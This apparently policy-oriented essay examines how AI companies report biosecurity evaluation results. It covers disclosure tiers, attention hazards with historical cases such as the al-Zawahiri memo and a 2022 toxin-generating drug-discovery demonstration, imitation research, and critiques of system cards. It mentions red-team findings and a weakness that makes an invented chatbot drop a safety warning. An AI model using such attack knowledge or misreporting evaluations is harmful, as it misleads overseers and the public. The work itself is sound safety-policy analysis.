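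Even after a company has announced that a model crossed a threshold, the details missing from its report can give away something more specific. If a study covers five models and the report names only four, readers who know which models were available may guess the fifth. If a company's earlier reports gave scores for three kinds of laboratory work and its latest gives only two, readers may guess that the missing one has become worrying. ISED advises evaluators who test safeguards to analyse what others could infer from the information they share. It makes sense to do the same for the information they leave out.

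One solution is for the company to choose the report's format before the test begins and use it whatever the result. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues could serve as a template. The company would then leave out the same parts after good and bad results, as in the last row of the table. For readers to trust this, it would have to announce the test and publish the format in advance. Otherwise it could change the format afterwards or drop an embarrassing report.

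The main drawback of a fixed format is that it must be safe for even the worst result a company might have to report. A company that adopts one therefore can't be more open about reassuring results, as some of the Forum's experts want. It can partly make up for this by showing the full evidence to the same outside reviewers every time and publishing their conclusion. ISED adds that overly rigid reporting may encourage gaming, since developers who know exactly what a report will contain can prepare for it.

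Unexpected findings are harder to deal with. A format written in advance may have no suitable place for them, and making an exception for dangerous surprises would reveal that something had gone wrong, because a company would use it only then. Sending every result through the same review could reduce this problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) describes this approach in a large laboratory uplift study that the Forum is helping to fund. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews all the results before publication and decides when to release them. Because the board reviews both good and bad results, the review itself doesn't reveal which kind was found, although an unusually long one might make people suspicious.

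A company could publish its section on weaknesses a fixed time after every release, such as six months, even if it had found none. The section would then be missing from every launch-day report, so its absence would reveal nothing. But if a weakness remained after six months, the company would have to either expose it or break the schedule, which would suggest that there was a problem.

### Two ladders from 2026

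Two newer proposals address questions that the Forum's tiers leave open, though neither is about biology. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is concerned with alignment research, which studies how to keep the goals and behaviour of AI systems compatible with human values. He proposes a ladder with four levels of disclosure:

- Level 0: the code, data and combined results are public.
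- Level 1: the same material is public, except for redacted passages that could help someone misuse a system.
- Level 2: vetted outsiders can see the sensitive material under agreed terms.
- Level 3: researchers announce now that they are withholding something and why, and release it when the risk has fallen.

Navaie compares this to the pharmaceutical industry, where companies keep manufacturing routes private but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. A reader can then judge the evidence without being able to make the drug.

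Level 3 works well for a weakness that has yet to be fixed, but poorly for a hazardous dataset, which may never become safe to release. The Forum's Tier 3, by contrast, can cover information that must stay secret permanently, but only weaknesses have a condition for wider sharing. Navaie requires a date or condition for reconsidering every restriction, which at least ensures that someone reviews it.

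He also specifies who decides, a question that the Forum's guide largely leaves to the evaluator. A committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. For each restriction, its members would write down:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would be enough
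- which level of the ladder applies
- when to reconsider the decision

A missing answer would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The members would sign a public log entry listing the kinds of material withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee in which at least half the members were new.

This would make it hard for a company to withhold an embarrassing result by calling it a hazard. Navaie argues that publishing the fact that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, doesn't defeat its purpose. That is true of a data hazard, since nobody can rebuild a dataset from a log entry, but it is less convincing for an attention hazard. If a company logs that it is withholding details of a weakness in its newest model until March, attackers learn that the weakness exists and that they have until March to find it. People reporting biosecurity evaluations could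 keep the log but delay such entries until the weakness is fixed, or use a standard entry for every evaluation.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers reviews in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. It focuses on how companies use AI internally. The company always receives the full findings, and the paper compares four options for what the public receives: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with the evidence. The first two protect secrets and may persuade more companies to take part, but outsiders can't check anything. A summary gives outsiders the conclusions without the evidence. A detailed report lets them judge the evidence, but it takes longer to prepare and carries the greatest risk of exposing a weakness.

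Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Companies could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely make them look bad. The evaluators would state whether the redactions affect their conclusions. SecureBio already follows similar rules for biosecurity. It withholds material that is hazardous or legally protected, says whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions, and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable results. To decide what is hazardous, it checks whether the material is among the BioTIER prompts that models should refuse, or consults people in academia, civil society and government.

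The four options also show that readers can interpret the same silence in opposite ways. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings while still disclosing the purpose and dates of the review. They warn that a bare statement that a review took place could give people a false sense of security. But someone who knows about the exit clause, and has seen other companies publish their findings, would suspect bad news. An attacker is more likely than a casual reader to study such details, so the clause could reassure the public while alerting attackers. If evaluators published only a bare statement after every review, the statement would no longer suggest bad news, but the public would learn almost nothing.

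### Sorting an invented report

Suppose a company called Larkspur tests whether its chatbot helps beginners make yoghurt, and treats yoghurt as a sensitive subject. It recruits 40 people. Half use the chatbot and the internet, and the rest use only the internet. The table sorts Larkspur's report by the Forum's tiers and includes the Forum's suggested compromise for model enhancements.

| Part of the report | Content | Tier |
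|---|---|---|
| Research question | Does the chatbot help beginners make yoghurt? | 1 |
| Methods in outline | Random assignment to two groups, one attempt each | 1 |
| Participants | Adults who had never made yoghurt | 1 |
| Model | The version of the chatbot on sale | 1 |
| Example task | "The milk is still liquid after eight hours. What is the likeliest cause?" | 1 |
| Headline scores | 14 of 20 succeeded with the chatbot, 9 of 20 without it | 1 |
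| Limitations | Few volunteers, and only one type of yoghurt | 1 |
| Full methods | Complete instructions and scoring rules | 2 |
| Detailed analysis | Which mistakes the chatbot helped people correct | 2 |
| Threat model | Who might misuse yoghurt-making skills, and how | 2 |
| Model enhancements | 30 hours of work, with use of a temperature sensor | 1 |
| | The exact instructions and software | 2 |
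| Specific weakness | A kind of request that makes the chatbot omit a food-safety warning | 3 until repaired |
| Datasets | 300 private test questions and the recipes used in training | 3 |

The chatbot group did better by 25 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 55, so the chatbot may have helped a great deal or not at all. The study shows neither that the chatbot is incapable nor that it has crossed a threshold. Under results-dependent disclosure, Larkspur could therefore call the result reassuring and publish the detailed analysis, or call it worrying and withhold most of the report. If Larkspur had settled on the table before recruiting anyone, it would publish the Tier 1 rows whatever the result, and readers could not infer the yoghurt result from the missing analysis.

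## How attention alone could raise the risk

Most of what the Frontier Model Forum would publish in Tier 1 contains nothing an attacker could use directly, but it could still influence what an attacker decides to try.

### The search argument

Bostrom argues that there are too many ways to do harm for an attacker to investigate them all, because reading, recruiting and experimenting take time and money. Experts in defence have already compared many of the possibilities, and they worry most about the ones they consider most potent. If they voice these worries in public, the attacker can start with those possibilities. Bostrom's example is a public debate that concentrates on defence against one class of weapon, which may signal to an adversary that this class is more promising than others. Defenders' conclusions therefore become more useful to an enemy as defenders get better at finding their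 own greatest vulnerabilities.

The argument assumes only that experts do better than chance at identifying the method that would work for an attacker, as some invented numbers show. Suppose only one of 100 possible methods would work for a particular attacker, who has time to investigate 10. Choosing at random, the attacker has a 10% chance of finding it. Now suppose that experts publicly worry about 20 of the methods, and the attacker investigates 10 of those at random. The chance of finding the workable method rises to 50% if it is among the 20 and falls to zero if it isn't. The list therefore helps the attacker whenever it has more than a 20% chance of including the workable method, which is the chance that 20 randomly chosen methods would include it.

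General warnings may not guide every attacker better than chance would. People who want to prevent catastrophes tend to rank dangers by how many lives are at stake, but a small group needs something it can carry out, and a list of the worst cases could consist largely of projects far beyond its means. An AI evaluation may be a better guide to what is feasible, because many evaluators ask what a beginner with a chatbot could do, which is close to what a poorly trained attacker would want to know.

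### Noticing, feasibility and fear

Publicity about evaluation results could make an attacker notice biological weapons, believe that an attack is feasible, or believe that it would cause fear. Someone might notice the weapons simply because companies test whether AI could help people make them. The finding by Zhang and colleagues that novices with AI outscored experts on some tests could make an attack seem feasible. Alarmed language from a company suggests that the subject frightens serious people, and an attacker who wants to spread terror may care about that as much as about the likely number of deaths.

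A report's effect on risk depends on which belief it changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 potential attackers have already noticed an option, a tenth of those consider it feasible, and a tenth of those think it would cause enough fear to be worthwhile. Nine people might then pursue it. A report that brings the option to the notice of the other 100 raises the number to 10. A report that doubles the share who consider it feasible raises it to 18, even if nobody new learns of the option. "Everyone already knows about this" is therefore an incomplete answer to the worry about attention.

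Reporters can't make readers forget an option they have noticed, but they can correct an exaggerated belief about its feasibility by describing the practical obstacles accurately. A sober tone also gives less encouragement to someone who hopes to cause panic.

### Repeating a public fact, and trying to suppress one

People who have heard of an idea may not think of it when they make a decision. Bostrom argues that discussing an idea already in the public domain can still do harm, because each discussion can make the idea more salient. An adversary can also treat the amount of "buzz" around an idea as a rough measure of its potential. Several experts who express the same worry are more persuasive than one, and every repetition reaches some people who missed the earlier ones.

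Psychologists have described two ways this might work in other settings, neither of which requires the information to be new. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, a study of deaths before and after the suicide of the actor Robin Williams, raises the possibility that reporting a method increases its "cognitive availability", or how readily it comes to mind, for a vulnerable person. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, draws on aggression research to argue similarly that people remember patterns of behaviour and recall one more easily if they have encountered it recently, often or vividly.

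Suppressing discussion of an idea can make matters worse, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in exploring it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom considers the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

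Buying a notorious book is easy and harmless, so the sales show how censorship stimulates curiosity, not how it affects people who plan violence. The example also comes from a biased sample, since a book that a government suppressed without anyone noticing would never become a famous example. Bostrom warns about clumsy suppression, which in this case meant a public fight over a book that people already knew about. An evaluator who leaves a detail out of the first draft attracts far less curiosity than a company that demands the detail's removal from a paper already online.

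### The al-Qaeda memo

The most direct evidence that experts' concern can interest an attacker is a message attributed to Ayman al-Zawahiri, then second-in-command of al-Qaeda. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found it by accident after his laptop was smashed while he was covering the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and he bought two used computers. In his account in *The Atlantic*, quoted by ArtsJournal (2004), Cullison says the computers came from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one of them. Pita and Gunaratna, in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, make clear that this account of the computers' origin rests at least partly on the seller's word.

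In a message dated 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri told Mohammed Atef, the group's military commander, that despite the extreme danger of these weapons, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy did so, he wrote, by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. The website 911plus reproduces the passage from Peter Bergen's book *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, where a note in brackets identifies the weapons as chemical and biological, so al-Zawahiri may not have been referring to biological weapons alone.

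The passage closely fits the argument about attention. Al-Zawahiri described noticing an option because the enemy had repeatedly expressed worry that it was feasible, which suggests that the repetition mattered.

In one message, a leader of a violent group gave his enemies' concern as the source of his interest. This doesn't prove that he was right, or that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored such weapons. He was trying to persuade a colleague, and the enemy's fear was a useful argument. English-language readers also depend on an abridged translation.

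Other evidence complicates his account. According to Pita and Gunaratna, al-Qaeda's formal structure already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated the group's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If he was right, al-Qaeda was responding to publicity that no expert could have withheld, because it came from a real attack.

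Pita and Gunaratna mention another possible source of interest in biological weapons. In November 1997 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television and claimed that the same amount of a biological agent could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of him doing so was allegedly found in Afghanistan. That would show that the image had reached the country, but not that it had prompted the interest.

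The message also shows how attention can lead a person to technical information. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on these weapons, found it useful and followed its references to scientific articles and other books. A warning that contained no technical detail may have led him to detailed technical publications.

The programme that followed began in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain the materials he needed and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A successor continued the work until the US-led invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory in late 2001. A US commission later concluded that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had thought, but Pita and Gunaratna do not report that it produced a usable weapon. If public warnings did prompt the programme, they led to one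 more attempt, but not a successful one.

### The drug-discovery demonstration of 2022

A more recent case involves Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new medicines and had no wish to do harm. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to speak at a conference about how such software could be misused. The company's scientists had worked on computer models of toxicity for years, but wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us". The invitation alone made them notice a possibility for misuse within their own expertise.

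Their software normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, but they set it to look for them instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, explained that the team did not make or test any of the molecules, or examine whether anyone could make the new ones. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, therefore treats the demonstration as evidence of how easily someone could redirect the software, not of how toxic the molecules were.

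The team published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. It described the experiment, the number of molecules and the general idea, but withheld details of the approach, which only the reviewers saw. Ekins recalls in a set of slides titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more details from what the team had already censored. The team later published more about how it had done the experiment, but never shared the molecules.

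The team and the journal handled the content much more carefully than the publicity. The journal released the commentary early by mistake, so the authors had no chance to prepare for the press and learned of the publication from blogs. To make up for the error, the journal made the commentary free to read for a month. Reviewers could not have predicted from the text that it would appear during a war waged by a country with a reputation for using chemical weapons, which Ekins thought increased the attention it received.

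Urbina and Ekins published partly to draw attention to misuse. They told Scientific American, for its article *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that they saw the work as a first step in doing so. The work did draw attention. Ekins's slides list a White House briefing in the month of publication, talks to arms-control bodies and defence agencies, and a telephone call from the FBI. The slides also include ten recommendations for preventing misuse, one of which is that scientists should disclose the potential for misuse in their publications. Such disclosure would make both defenders and attackers more aware of that potential.

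The only direct evidence of an unwanted effect is Ekins's parenthetical remark that people had emailed to ask for the molecules. He didn't say how many or who they were, and they could have been curious chemists, journalists or people with worse intentions. Publishing the idea therefore created some demand for the data, and withholding the data left that demand unmet. Nobody appears to have measured whether attempts to misuse such software became more common, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since people who try rarely announce it. Ekins himself ended up uncertain about publication, crediting it in his slides with more engagement on misuse but also asking whether it should have happened at all.

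Critics thought the demonstration proved less than its publicity implied. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative cancer research, countered that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI inventing more. In *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, for Asimov Press, Chris Bassil listed practical obstacles, such as unstable compounds and hard-to-obtain raw materials, and complained that media outlets had run "doomsday headlines" anyway. Headlines that omitted these obstacles could have led readers to overestimate how feasible such weapons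 were more than the commentary did.

The technical lesson of this chemistry case doesn't transfer to biology, because proposing a molecule on a computer is a different task from helping a person work with living organisms. The way the story spread is more relevant. Editors could remove details from the text but not the idea that made it newsworthy, and the authors lost control of the timing. A result about chatbots might attract more misuse in one respect, because few readers in 2022 had drug-design software or knew how to use it, whereas anyone who reads that a popular chatbot is good at biology can open it and try.

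### Whether publicity causes imitation

Researchers can't run an experiment on whether warnings inspire biological attacks, and real attacks are too rare for statistical analysis, but they have studied whether publicity leads people to imitate other kinds of violence. The evidence is best for suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined studies of suicide rates before and after media reports, and MinnPost's *Media coverage of celebrity suicides linked to meaningful rise in suicide rates* (2020) summarises their findings and the limits of the evidence. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) looked for a similar pattern in American shootings.

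| Event or coverage | Data | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of a celebrity's suicide | 14 studies | 13% more suicides over about a month | 8% to 18% |
| Reports that included the method | 11 studies | 30% more suicides by the same method | 18% to 44% |
| General reporting on suicide | 5 studies | 0.2% more suicides for each additional article, over about a day | −0.3% to 0.8% |
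| Mass killing with firearms, four or more killed | 176 incidents | 0.30 further incidents | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| School shooting | 188 incidents | 0.22 further incidents | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Mass shooting, three or fewer killed | 373 incidents | 0.28 further incidents | 0.00 to 0.62 |

The suicide results suggest that the subject of a report matters less than how specific it is. General reporting had no detectable effect, but suicides rose after reports about an admired person, and the increase was larger for the method described. Other research that Mohiyeddini reviews links stories about people who coped with a crisis to a fall in suicides. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily records from South Korea from 2005 to 2018 and found a quicker response. Suicides rose by 16.4% on average within a day of reports of a celebrity's suicide, and people responded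 more strongly to celebrities of their own gender.

All the studies that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined were observational, so they can't prove that coverage caused the deaths. The reassuring result for general reporting is based on only five studies, which typically followed people for a single day. As MinnPost notes, that result doesn't rule out harm from particular kinds of general report.

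For the shootings, Towers and colleagues used a model that epidemiologists would recognise. The expected number of incidents on a given day is a baseline plus a contribution from every earlier incident:

expected incidents today = baseline + *N* × (sum of the fading effects of earlier incidents)

*N* is the average number of new incidents that one incident inspires. The effect of each incident fades exponentially, and for mass killings with firearms the best-fitting average duration was about 13 days. With *N* at 0.30, one such killing adds roughly 0.02 expected incidents on the following day, when the overall average is 0.08 a day. The baseline can change over time, so that a gradual rise in violence isn't counted as contagion.

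Towers and colleagues did not measure media coverage. They inferred its role partly from the last row of the table, where they found no statistically significant contagion among less deadly shootings. Towers told Smithsonian Magazine, for *Shootings and Mass Murders Seem to Be Contagious*, that such shootings were so common that they rarely got beyond the local news. But the estimate for them, 0.28, is almost the same as the 0.30 for mass killings, and it fell short of significance because it was less precise. The comparison therefore provides little support for the idea that contagion depends on national coverage.

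Studies that examined mass shootings in other ways disagree. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* counted online news reports and found an association between coverage of one incident and the timing of the next, although it considered only the most recent incident before each shooting. Mohiyeddini cites a study by Lankford and Tomek that found no clustering beyond chance, and one by Fox and colleagues that found shootings increased coverage but coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings. Some of the disagreement comes from how studies define a mass shooting. As The Trace (2023) points out, most mass shootings get little or no national coverage, so a study that counts them all includes many that few potential imitators could have heard about.

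Studies of individual offenders suggest that publicity affects the choice of method more than the wish to do harm. Mohiyeddini quotes criminologist Ray Surette's conclusion that offenders take instructions from the media more than motivations. Copying is also more common in theft and similar crimes, where a usable technique is valuable, than in violence that expresses anger or despair. These findings fit Bostrom's argument, in which the attacker already wants to do harm and is looking for a way to do it. They give less support to the fear that an evaluation report would turn peaceful readers into attackers.

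Resemblance alone is poor evidence of imitation. In a 2002 Texas murder trial, an expert witness testified that a television drama had shown a very similar crime shortly beforehand, and prosecutors suggested that the defendant had copied it. No such episode existed, and an appeal court overturned the conviction. Mohiyeddini would infer influence only from a dated change in someone's searches, plans or messages after exposure that their earlier state of mind doesn't explain just as well. By that standard, the al-Qaeda message is suggestive at best, because there is no record of what al-Zawahiri was planning before he heard the warnings.

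None of these acts is much like a biological attack. Someone who imitates a shooting within 13 days needs no scientific training, while building a biological weapon would take long enough for a brief impulse to fade. An evaluation report also has no celebrity or notorious killer for readers to identify with, so it is closer to general reporting on suicide than to the stories with the largest effects. These studies make it plausible that publicity can steer people who are already dangerous, but their percentages can't be applied to AI evaluations.

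### Would attackers have known anyway?

One objection to the attention hazard is that determined groups already know about biological weapons, and the evidence supports this for large, organised groups. Harmouch (2025), writing in *The Washington Quarterly*, describes al-Qaeda's leaders as openly committed to weapons of mass destruction, with al-Zawahiri in charge of its nuclear and biological efforts and the propagandist Anwar al-Awlaki justifying the use of such weapons. Aum Shinrikyo attempted a biological attack in 1993, long before anyone could ask a chatbot about one. It had money and equipment, and it failed for reasons other than a lack of awareness.

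The objection is weaker for small cells and people acting alone. When Pita and Gunaratna reviewed the manuals that jihadists had posted online by about 2009, they found almost nothing on biological weapons. People who relied on such manuals may have given these weapons little thought. The objection also addresses only whether people notice the option, not whether they think it is feasible. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo knew that biological weapons existed, and their failures could have persuaded others that making one was too difficult. A credible report that AI had removed some of the difficulty could change the minds of people who have known about biological weapons for decades.

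### Could publicity divert attackers to something that fails?

If biological weapons are as hard to make as these failures suggest, publicity might save lives by tempting attackers to waste time on them. This is plausible, since Surette's work suggests that media coverage does influence the choice of method. But neither of the best-known groups gave up other violence. After its biological attack failed, Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon in 1994 and 1995. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, while its biological programme was still going, and the few thousand dollars it spent on early biological work can't have diverted much from its other plans.

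Diverting attackers from conventional to biological weapons can increase the expected number of deaths even if it makes their attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a conventional attack has a 20% chance of killing 10 people and a biological one has a 0.1% chance of killing 10,000. The biological attack is 200 times less likely to succeed, but its expected death toll is 10, compared with 2 for the conventional attack. Switching would save lives on average only if the biological attack had less than a 0.02% chance of success. Any help that AI gives with the difficult steps raises that chance, so diversion is a poor argument for publicising results that show AI has become more helpful.

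### Does one more report matter?

With chatbots and biological weapons in the news throughout 2026, another report may add little to what attackers have already heard. The finding that general articles about suicide had no detectable effect is consistent with this, although it covers a different kind of harm over a very short period. Al-Zawahiri's reference to repeated warnings suggests otherwise, but he was describing a time when he says his group was not yet aware of the option. A further reminder would have less effect on an attacker who already has the option in mind.

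How much a new report adds therefore depends on how specific it is. The general claim that AI might help someone make a biological weapon has been public for years, and an evaluator who repeats it probably changes few minds. Headlines have been much vaguer about which models help most, what kinds of work they help with, and how much training the people they help have. The first report to answer one of these questions gives attackers new information.

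## What withholding costs, and how to weigh it against the risk

The details that would help an attacker are often the ones that customers, scientists and governments need to judge whether a company's claims about its model are true. If the company leaves them out, outsiders can't tell whether an alarming result came from a dangerous model or a badly designed test, and they have just as little reason to trust a reassuring result.

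McCaslin and colleagues argue that officials need thorough documentation to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. A government that overestimates the danger might restrict useful research, while one that underestimates it might neglect defences that take a long time to build. This evidence matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't take them back after release.

### Epoch AI's review of the companies' tests

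Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to find out how much an outsider could learn from what companies publish. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests that eight developers described in their most recent system cards.

| Developer | Model | Biological tests reported | Share that were benchmarks |
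|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 10 | about 40% |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 4 | about 50% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | about 80% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | some, with almost no detail | unknown |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | various | none found | none |

Ho and Berg could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, because most benchmarks had example questions they could look at. They wrote that they could do little more than take the companies' word on the other tests.

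One of these was an uplift trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people with planning tasks related to biological weapons. Participants who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and Anthropic appeared to treat a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. The scale may have gone higher, but the system card gave neither its range nor the scoring rubric, so readers couldn't tell how close the model had come to the threshold. The cards from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual test.

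Ho and Berg could criticize the public tests much more usefully than the private ones. One public benchmark asks models to find errors that its designers had inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubted that this measures anything dangerous, since an attacker could read the correct protocol. They also found a probable mistake in Anthropic's system card, which called a virology benchmark "saturated", meaning that models score too high for it to measure further progress, although the best score on record was 43.8%. They could challenge this claim because other people had published the benchmark's design and earlier results, and they probably could not have caught a similar mistake about a private test.

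A result that outsiders can't check can still influence policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which advises policymakers, contrasts earlier uplift studies that found little or no effect with a recent one that found substantial help. It cites Anthropic's system card for the recent study, so this appears to be the trial that Ho and Berg couldn't interpret. The report calls the study "real-world", which a policymaker might take to mean work in a laboratory, but Ho and Berg list it among trials that don't test hands-on skill.

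Comparisons between companies were also difficult. Outsiders couldn't tell how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although Ho and Berg considered the two companies' models about equally capable overall. Independent evaluators made some comparisons, but they published less often, and in two cases they didn't name the models.

Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that chatbots could help amateurs build biological weapons. But they thought the danger was plausible enough that Anthropic was largely right to apply stricter safeguards. Their review covers system cards from mid-2025, and companies have since published more findings from outside evaluators, such as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. The review is still useful because it shows that, with so much withheld, a well-informed reader couldn't confirm whether the models were dangerous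 or safe.

### Limits that openness can't remove

Some evidence would be missing even if every company published everything it had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes this to legal risks that lead researchers to use proxy tasks and to the classification of relevant data.

A proxy study can fully disclose what its volunteers did, as the Los Alamos study with harmless bacteria did. But judging how well success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one requires information about weapons work, much of which is hazardous or classified. Governments also classify data on how other states use AI, so officials with security clearance may know things that could change the public assessment but that independent scientists can't examine.

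The same review lists uneven reporting among the gaps in the evidence. Some developers describe their chemical and biological results in detail, while others withhold them entirely because they are sensitive. Most evaluations also test only one tool at a time, so according to the review, it is unclear whether the results overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### A reporting standard that leaves room for secrets

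McCaslin and colleagues wrote their standard, STREAM, so that outsiders could check a system card without companies having to publish anything dangerous. They released it in August 2025 after feedback from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** what the test measures, which threat model it informs, what scores would be worrying or reassuring, and an example question with an answer
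- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there were, what form they took and how people or software graded the answers
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to bring out its abilities
- **Performance:** typical scores, the uncertainty around them and results under other conditions
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test and who they were, or why a human comparison wasn't possible
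- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what result would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed

A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion, and only information in the system card itself counts. If a benchmark's paper reports human scores and the company doesn't repeat them in the card, the company gets no credit. This makes cards longer, but a reader can find all the evidence in one place.

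Companies may redact most of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex it is. McCaslin and colleagues include a model answer with almost all the technical content blacked out, and a note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and typical in its level of detail. Readers learn more about the test from this than they would from an easy, harmless example.

For other sensitive details, the company can show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print the body's statement in the card. A company that does this loses no points. The statement's value depends on its wording, since "we have seen the scoring rubric" is much weaker than "we checked the rubric and found that it measures what the company claims".

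STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could score full marks for a useless test, but only by reporting enough for readers to see that it was useless. A more serious limitation is that the first version covers only benchmarks, with some preliminary advice on uplift studies. It should help with private benchmarks, but Ho and Berg already found benchmarks the easiest tests to interpret. The uplift trials and red-team exercises they struggled to interpret need their own criteria.

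### Is "information hazard" sometimes an excuse?

Ho and Berg accept that hazards justify some of the secrecy, possibly including the missing rubric in Anthropic's trial. They doubt that this is "the full story", because companies also omit facts that would be of little use to an attacker. Their examples are the range of possible scores, the methods used to bring out a model's abilities, and the identity of the red-teamers. Knowing a test's maximum score would not help anyone build a weapon, but the methods are a more debatable example, since the Frontier Model Forum's experts disagreed about publishing them.

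Companies also have a motive to reveal less. A developer that reports a dangerous ability may have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release, so it can gain from testing less thoroughly or describing the results vaguely. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies in other industries that misused safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show what can happen when outsiders can't check a company's evidence, though they don't show that any AI company has done the same.

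More relevant evidence comes from AI tests unrelated to weapons. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings used to run the model. On tests that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of these details and outsiders supplied 16.6%. AI benchmarks commonly test subjects such as mathematics and programming, so fear of biological misuse can't explain most of these omissions. Haste, habit and trade secrets are likelier causes, and they probably affect biology reports too.

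Independent checks were also rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Reuel and colleagues did not study biosecurity separately, but it is unlikely to do better, because few people can see the tests.

The reply to this charge is that a company may be unable to prove publicly that a hazard is real without revealing it. To outsiders, its silence looks the same as that of a company with a weak test. Navaie would address this with the signed justifications and public log described earlier. Outsiders could then object that a restriction covers more than its threat model justifies, that the committee is too close to the researchers, or that a restriction has continued past its review date. The decision would be documented and open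 to challenge instead of being left to "informal discretion".

Someone who challenges a restriction under this system still has to argue about material they haven't seen. An independent body that has seen it, as in STREAM, could tell them whether the hazard is real. The two proposals therefore work better together. If a company refuses both, outsiders have more reason to suspect that it is using the hazard as an excuse to withhold results.

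### What does this publication add?

Lewis and colleagues would ask how much a piece of information adds to what is already widely available, and whether it would help defenders more than attackers. They reject simply choosing a point between openness and secrecy. Three disputes over laboratory research show how hard these questions can be to answer.

When researchers withheld the genetic sequence of the supposedly new toxin described earlier, they also kept it from laboratories that might have developed a treatment. Sharing more would have helped people assess the danger sooner. Lewis and colleagues think that at least limited disclosure may have been better, partly because the worst plausible outcome was a weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe.

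A virus study that an Australian team published in 2001 was held to a higher bar because the worst outcome could have threatened civilisation. The team was looking for a way to control mouse numbers when it got an unexpected and alarming result. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise repeat the experiment without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper could only do harm. Other experts later credited it with showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough and with prompting work on drugs.

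In the third dispute, over two virus studies in 2011, an American advisory board recommended against publication. Supporters wanted the findings available to scientists who monitor natural outbreaks, and opponents feared that someone would use them to make a dangerous virus. Lewis and colleagues describe nature as one of the "bad actors" because secrecy would hinder people trying to detect a natural threat. They report that the arguments remained largely unresolved.

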